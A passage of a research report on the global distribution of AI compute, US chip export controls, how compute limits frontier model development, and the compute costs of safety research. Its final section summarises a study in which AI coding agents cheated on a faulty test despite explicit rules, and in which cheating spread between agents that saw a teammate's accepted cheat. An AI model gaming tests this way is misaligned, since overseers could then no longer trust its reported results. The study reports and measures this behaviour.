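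The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is 38 per cent in the first case and about half in the second, though a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which count only installed chips. Their share is therefore probably under half. The rest goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for images, biology and robotics.

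The current distribution of compute among companies may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies kept up OpenAI's pace, their combined share would double in two and a half years. The table is also a year old, and a single contract can change the ranking. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor SpaceXAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

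### Money, customers and the cloud

American companies could buy so many chips partly because they had the money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at some $670 billion, about 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide spending on data centres is almost $1 trillion, so these companies account for about two thirds of it. Their share of spending is close to the US share of compute, although they build some of their data centres abroad.

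Few other companies could pay for this much computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70 per cent a year and now takes most of their operating profits. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than US companies even if the US government had let them buy freely.

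The hyperscalers also had businesses that could use the chips from the start. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the three largest cloud companies, with customers, sales staff and data centres. Meta has no cloud division, but it sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year and credits AI recommendations with much of its recent growth. Such companies take less risk by ordering chips early, because they can use the chips themselves if AI developers rent fewer than expected.

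Another reason is demand from American AI developers, which has grown very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's annual report attributes a meaningful amount of the company's revenue to cloud rentals by "one AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI. With customers of this size, a cloud company can build a campus for a single tenant, as Amazon did in Indiana.

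None of this fully explains why the data centers are in the United States, because developers can train models on chips in another country, as ByteDance does in Malaysia, and American companies can invest wherever returns are highest.

### Speed of construction

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a financial model to compare data centres in different countries, taking account of construction and equipment costs, running costs, revenue, taxes and the time each project needs. They find that the most important factor in choosing a location is "time to power", meaning how soon a site can start operating.

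For an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, a one-year delay costs more than $500 million over the life of the project, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less than the delay. Removing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60 per cent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. On these numbers, a company should be willing to pay at least twice the American price for power if it could open a year earlier.

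Most of the money spent on a data centre goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. Cheap land or labour therefore makes little difference, while a late opening postpones all of the revenue.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates top the paper's ranking of countries, largely because major projects there move fastest. Germany comes last and has the longest timelines. According to the paper, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known site in operation.

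The ranking depends heavily on how quickly each country can build. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, and building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second. The American advantage in this model therefore comes more from permits and grid connections, which governments can change, than from any lasting difference in costs. Speed also cannot fully explain where computing power is located. The Emirates do as well as the United States in the ranking but do not have its five hyperscalers, and all countries other than the United States and China together have only 18 per cent of the world's compute.

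### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls explain why China has so little of the world's compute, but not why the United States has so much more than Europe or Japan. Italy and South Korea could buy Nvidia's chips throughout this period, yet have no known major site.

A rough calculation shows how much the controls could matter. The customs data in the previous section give the United States 72 per cent of the world's compute, China 10 and everyone else 18. If China had three times as much compute and nobody else had less, the American share would be 60 per cent. If supply were fixed and the other countries gave up chips in proportion to their holdings, it would be 56 per cent. In both cases the United States would still have most of the world's compute, but it would have about twice as much as China instead of about seven times as much.

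The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making such chips. Nvidia responded by making special versions for China, such as the H800 and later the H20. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened it. The new rule covered more chips and more countries, and the accompanying rule on chipmaking equipment added licence requirements for 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The licence requirement for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries dates from November 2023.

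In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. The controls now also cover high-bandwidth memory, which is very important for China's own chips.

The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never took full effect. The Biden administration published it, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in office. It would have sorted the world into tiers with different licence requirements for AI chips, and it was the first to restrict exports of the parameters of some unpublished models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License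 Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In 2025 the US government tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped the company's legal exports to China for a time, and later approved limited sales. IFP writes that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the administration announced on 8 December that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China.

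The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips. Under the rule, they would consider each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 units of total processing performance and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H200 scores about 16,000. A GB200 scores about 40,000, so Blackwell chips of that class did not qualify for this review.

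The exporter also had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. Officials would still refuse licenses by default for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so the government was more willing to license an H200 for Shanghai than for a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia.

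Researchers at the Center for a New American Security argued that the change would greatly strengthen Chinese AI. It was less clear how many chips would arrive, since Chinese customs officials at first blocked them, as TIME reported.

The next two steps closed gaps outside China. After the May 2025 announcement, some companies apparently assumed that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms no longer needed licences. Quartz (2026) reports concern that firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwell chips this way. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance stating that the 2023 licence requirement had never lapsed. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the government had suspended only the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule.

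Renting chips remained legal, and Chinese firms did a lot of it. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of Tencent, which agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips at a Japanese cloud provider, roughly 35,000 H100e or 2 per cent of what OpenAI used at the time. Supporters of a ban argued that it made no sense to forbid selling a chip but allow renting it. Opponents replied that renting kept Chinese firms dependent on American technology, might let American intelligence agencies see their work, and allowed Washington to threaten to cut off access later. The House of Representatives passed a bill to treat remote access as an export, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

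The administration acted first, with a 19 November 2026 rule requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Several of its details affect where companies will build. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among linked data centres, because the rule counts their combined capacity. Data centres that already provide compute to Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the restriction on model parameters, Morrison Foerster reports.

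The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," as quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

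The rule could push capacity towards the United States. Its exemption for American-headquartered companies gives them an advantage over local competitors in the five countries concerned (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand). The rule may also change where Chinese firms rent compute. Tan points out that selling chips to an American data centre is not an export, so the bureau has little power over who rents them. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent in the United States. If they did, the American share of hosted compute would rise, but China's share of used compute would not fall.

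### What could lower the American share

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the chips at the end of the year were less than a year old. When the stock grows this fast, a country's share can change quickly. If the United States started a year with 72 per cent of the stock, the stock tripled, and half of the new chips went to American sites, its share would fall to 57 per cent by the end of the year.

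Phillips-Robins and colleagues name limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as growing obstacles to building in the United States. All three hinder construction mainly by delaying it. In their model, a local campaign that holds up a project for a year costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. American companies could build in Canada or Finland instead, which would reduce the share of computing power located in the United States but not the share American companies own.

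The distinction between where compute is located and who owns it also applies to the Gulf states, which offer energy and capital to attract developers. A 5-gigawatt campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi would lower the share of compute on American soil, but it would lower the American-owned share only to the extent that others owned the chips. War is the main uncertainty. In the Carnegie model, an 18-month delay would drop the Emirates to fourth place. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, possibly including money for American projects.

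Chinese chip production is a smaller threat for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output of computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the four-year-old H100.

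High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but by 2028 Huawei's weaker processors will matter more, because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028.

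## How compute limits who can develop the strongest models

A developer has to divide its chips among experiments, the final training runs that produce its models, and inference for customers. In 2024, final training runs took only a small part of OpenAI's compute, although people usually mean the final run when they ask what a model cost.

### Where a developer's compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and the rest on inference. The numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are forecasts. The estimate also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

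Epoch AI estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With 70,000 chips, 128 days and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $430 million, less than a tenth of the research budget. With every input at the top of its range, including a price of $3, the cost would be $1.2 billion, still under a quarter. Most of the rest of the budget went on experiments.

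A typical experiment is a small training run. Researchers who have an idea for a better mix of training data train one small model with it and one without. If the idea helps, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that improves a small model may not improve a big one. They also do trial runs before a large training run to find faults while they are still easy to fix.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The research share fell, but the total budget grew to about $17 billion, so research spending rose to roughly $8 billion.

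Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Its finance chief believes the company would have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Both had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI was defending its enormous spending on data centres, but wider figures also suggest a shortage of compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

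### Fewer trials as well as smaller models

A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have had $500 million. One training run the size of GPT-4.5's would have left it about $70 million for all its experiments that year, while OpenAI had billions. It could train a smaller model and keep more money for experiments, but it would still run far fewer than OpenAI and could not afford to test its ideas at the largest sizes. Some of the best ideas help mainly in large training runs. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute as training runs get larger, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

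Small developers also have to run the experiments. Epoch AI found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, although Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

In the best-known claim of cheap AI development, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training one of its models at $5.576 million, based on about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives pointed out that this figure covered only the successful final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. It excluded the hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning, and inference. The run itself was cheap, but comparing its cost with an American company's whole budget is a mistake.

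Compute may be becoming a tighter limit on research because AI is easing some of the other limits. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how coding agents have changed its work, OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may grow in importance as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Its compute had also grown a lot, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. The agents also need compute. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay.

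That month also showed how quickly researchers fill spare capacity. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the compute used for Astra-class runs fell by 59 per cent. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, and they moved other models onto the chips. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, those models' increased use offset about 85 per cent of the drop, and its percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

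### The expected lag and the measured one

Suppose that a developer's capability depended only on the size of its fleet. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A rival with a tenth of the compute would then be where OpenAI stood *t* years earlier, where 4 to the power *t* equals 10:

*t* = ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months.

The top five American developers have about 10 times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, so on this assumption Chinese models should be about 20 months behind. But since 2023 they have trailed American models by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

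Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters, and several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to find the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in its previous study. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as a match if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of simulated re-scorings. When Epoch AI required an outright higher score, the average gap was six months.

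*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and a simpler rule, counting the days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR to compare the length of tasks that models can complete.

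Researchers measure cyber skills separately because of the danger of misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the later GLM-5.3.

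| Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Best open-weight models, length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Leading open-weight models, cyber skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
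| GLM-5.3, cyber skills (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lags are probably somewhat longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more to public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Even doubling the four-month lag would leave it well short of 20 months.

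The link between compute and capability is even looser for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 trillion trillion operations, about a ninetieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 six months earlier. Kimi scored 148 and Grok 4 scored 147, which is effectively a tie given the uncertainty. GPT-5 scored 150 with about eleven times Kimi's compute, while the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 with almost four times Kimi's compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative because their developers publish little, but the errors would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

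### How developers make do with less

Part of the explanation is that companies should be compared by their research compute rather than their total compute. OpenAI uses half of its compute to serve customers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can leave much of that work to others, because anyone with the hardware can run the model. If a company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute put 80 per cent of it into research, it would have 16 per cent of OpenAI's research compute. The simple formula then gives a lag of 16 months instead of 20. The company can also concentrate on one or two large models, while OpenAI's releases around 2024 included a video generator and several small versions of its main model.

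Better algorithms help more. DeepSeek invented a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that needs much less memory, and a cheaper method of training models by trial and error. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity pushes small developers towards such risky ideas, since a failed experiment wastes more on a huge training run than on a small one. But it doubts that small developers innovate faster overall. Larger companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. Google produced the Transformer, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

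Developers behind the frontier can learn from published papers, from staff who change jobs, or just from knowing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But copying takes time. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release and needed three months to train a model with it would be at least three months behind. The leaders can copy too, most easily from open-weight developers, so shared methods make everyone more efficient without changing the gap in compute.

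Training on a stronger model's outputs, which developers call distillation, mainly helps those who are behind. They ask the stronger model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error what the stronger model already does. The amount of data can be modest. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, if each of its alleged 10 million exchanges ran to about 10,000 tokens.

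How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Epoch AI's comparison of distilled and ordinary models implies savings of several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems, but only severalfold on a test of science questions. Epoch AI guesses that distillation requires several times less compute across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Very small models also retain much less of the original model's ability. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 80 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent.

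The simple formula can include shared methods and distillation. If shared methods make all compute *k* times as productive each year, and distillation makes the follower's compute *s* times as productive, then

lag in years = ln(10 / *s*) / ln(4*k*).

| Yearly gain from shared methods (*k*) | Follower's gain from distillation (*s*) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | None (1) | 20 months |
| 3 | None (1) | 11 months |
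| None (1) | 4 | 8 months |
| 3 | 4 | 4 months |

The 3 and the 4 are round numbers for illustration, and other combinations would fit as well. Still, the formula shows that a tenfold gap in compute is compatible with a lag of four months. It also shows that shared methods alone are unlikely to produce that lag, because without distillation they would have to make compute 250 times as productive every year.

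American and Chinese officials disagree about whether Chinese developers distil American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the White House accused the company of copying Anthropic's model through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that a White House official also suggested Moonshot had got round the chip controls. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), distillation uses American data centres to generate the training data, which leaves Chinese developers' own chips free for other work.

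Foreign chips, rented abroad or smuggled in, are the remaining substitute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Epoch AI uses 690 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI's H100s and GB200s, and at those rates 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e. That total is towards or above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling up to the end of 2025, though the newer figure may cover a longer period.

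### What happens when access shrinks

Moonshot's expectations suggest that these substitutes don't fully make up for a follower's lost compute. The company normally puts out a major release about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to make the American rule of November 2026 sound harmful, and nobody has yet seen the rule's effect. But the expectation fits the way developers use compute, since those with less wait longer for experiments as well as for the final training run.

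The delay would lengthen Moonshot's lag even if its new models were as good as before. As long as closed models keep improving, a model falls another day behind each day until its successor is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters, and 93 days behind a month later. If every new model started two months behind, the average lag would be five months with a release every six months, and eight months with a release every twelve. Other open-weight developers might release newer models in the meantime, but many of them are Chinese and subject to the same rule.

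Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but delayed it. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on computing could push the launch into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, better algorithms made up for much of the missing compute, but Z.AI evidently still wanted the larger model.

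### Decisive input or one among several

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much. Every model to top Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, which supports this conclusion. The main weakness of that evidence is that the United States also has most of the money and attracts many of the best researchers, including Chinese ones, so a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of chips from the effect of the people using them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

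Others give more weight to skill. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted an expert as saying that American chip curbs had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". Having chips has also not been enough for some American companies. Grok 4 used more training compute than any other model in these comparisons, but it scored barely higher than OpenAI's older o3, and GPT-5 passed it a month later with about an eighth of the compute. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, yet its Ergo is about three months behind Moonshot's best model. However, Amazon rents out much of its capacity, and how much it used for Ergo is unknown.

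The evidence best fits the view that compute matters more for leading than for following. Copying and distillation require an existing stronger model, so they can bring a developer close to the frontier but not past it. To get ahead, a developer has to find new methods itself, which takes experiments that a small fleet of chips cannot run. Epoch AI does not rule out that a small developer could get ahead with a large enough algorithmic breakthrough.

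Automated research could widen the leaders' advantage in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model as researchers. Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. The restrictions of late 2026 will not show how much of any growth in the gap is due to compute, because Chinese developers are losing rented chips and access to American models' outputs at the same time.

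## Which kinds of safety research need large amounts of compute

Most kinds of safety research need far less compute than a frontier training run, and some need only a chip or two. The cost depends mainly on what researchers need to do with a model. Adjusting a small model is cheap, running a large one thousands of times costs more, and training a new one can cost anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of dollars.

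### Theory and small models

A proof needs no AI chips, and experiments on small models need few. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof with small-model experiments, all of which ran on two H100s.

Developers train reasoning models intensively on mathematics and code, which can undo some of the models' earlier safety training. A common remedy is to train the model on safe answers written by a larger one, but that can weaken its reasoning. Lee and colleagues had the model write its own examples instead. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful request, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and used a second model to filter out any that were unsafe. Then they trained the original model on the rest, along with its ordinary answers to harmless requests.

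The theoretical part explains why this might work. Among the answers the safety filter would accept, those the model already tends to give require the smallest change to the model. Another model's answers require a larger change unless they follow the same pattern. The instruction to refuse also shifts the pattern somewhat, and the proof puts an upper limit on that shift.

On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the method cut the average of three harmful-answer rates and one rate of needless refusals from 48 to 30 per cent, while the average reasoning score fell only from 45 to 44. Training took about a seventh as long as with a standard form of reinforcement learning, which has to generate new answers throughout training. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

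### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes and generates text. If they know which concept to look for, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept in the activations. Finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance takes much more compute than training a probe, which needs little. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder.

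A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a larger model's activations. It takes an activation **x**, which in Google's Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers, and turns it into a much longer list **f**, with anything from 16,000 to a million entries. Entries below a threshold become zero, and so do nearly all of them. A second step tries to rebuild the original activation from the few that remain. Training minimises

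(error in the rebuilt activation)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **f**).

The first term keeps the description accurate, the second keeps it short, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which passages of text make a given entry non-zero, and these passages often have something recognisable in common. For example, one entry in a Google DeepMind demonstration responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

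Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained and published sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training a single autoencoder took little compute. One with 131,000 entries processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's old TPUv3 chips, so the 8 billion activations in its training data would take about a day. But the researchers wanted to cover three places in every layer of two models, plus parts of a third, at several levels of sparsity, which required more than 2,000 autoencoders. In total, they used over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the project needed more than 6 × 10²². Google DeepMind (2024) also put the total at about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

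The project also needed a lot of fast storage. Each activation consists of 3,584 four-byte numbers, so saving 8 billion of them takes about 100 tebibytes for one place in one layer. The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes). The researchers stored the activations instead of rerunning Gemma whenever they needed them, because they calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating it once. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk.

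Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first version, and its networks have over a trillion parameters in total. Some of the new tools follow a calculation through several layers, because a model may spread one concept across them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that the arithmetic for such a tool, if done naively, grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers quadruples the work. With software that skips the zeros, the work only roughly doubles. They also saved time by starting from the finished single-layer networks. Even so, they trained tools spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, of 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the others, they combined four layers.

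Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the cost of training a full set of autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Publishing trained autoencoders removes much of that limit, because using one takes very little compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how unusually large activations distort autoencoders, evaluates published ones for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 models. It uses at most 150,000 activations for each, whereas the Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on 4 to 16 billion.

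Researchers who want to improve autoencoders still have to train some, but they don't need a full set. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new training method on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with up to 500 million tokens, an eighth of the number used to train the smallest Gemma Scope autoencoders. Relying on a company's autoencoders works well as long as the company is willing to pay to train the full set, but it limits outside researchers to the models the company chose.

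### Training a model from the start

Some safety questions depend on what a model learns from its training data, and researchers can't answer them using published models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examines whether developers can make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous material before training. Anyone can retrain a published model, so a safeguard added at the end of training is easy to remove. A model that was never trained on the material might be harder to misuse, since an attacker would have to teach it the subject. To test this fairly, researchers need at least two models that differ only in whether the data was filtered, and each variation on the filter requires another training run.

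A standard formula gives the approximate cost of one run:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* used a 6.9-billion-parameter design and about 500 billion tokens of web text. Rounding to 7 billion parameters, one run takes

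6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak at 16-bit precision, the run takes 52.5 million chip-seconds, or about 14,600 H100-hours. The project's cluster of 128 H100s would finish the run in just under five days. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the range Epoch AI used in its estimates for OpenAI, one run costs between $29,000 and $44,000.

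The project's compute contract was worth $476,000 and covered all the pretraining. At those prices, it would have paid for 11 to 16 full runs, though the actual number was probably lower because runs fail and clusters are often slower than planned. A well-funded group outside the large companies could afford a contract of this size.

The same study on a much larger model would not be. The table treats some of the larger projects in this report as if they had all used H100s at the same speed and a price of $2 an hour.

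| Project | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | 14,600 | $29,000 |
| All the Gemma Scope autoencoders (2024) | 6.3 × 10²² | 44,000 | $87,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $690 million |

Comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model would cost about $16 million at the size of Kimi K2.5 and $1.4 billion at the size of Grok 4. Nobody would spend $1.4 billion on a safety experiment. A frontier developer could still learn something by filtering the data for a model it already planned to train, but it would have no unfiltered version to compare it with.

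### Running models that already exist

Other researchers study how finished models behave and use compute only for inference. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

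Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work.

The number of agents grew with the number of comparisons. Vaid used 20,111 agents across 17 experiments, most of which had 84 agents for each variation. Nearly half of the agents were in one experiment, in which Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents and tracked how the cheating spread between neighbours over several rounds. A researcher can't study this spread with three or four agents, however capable.

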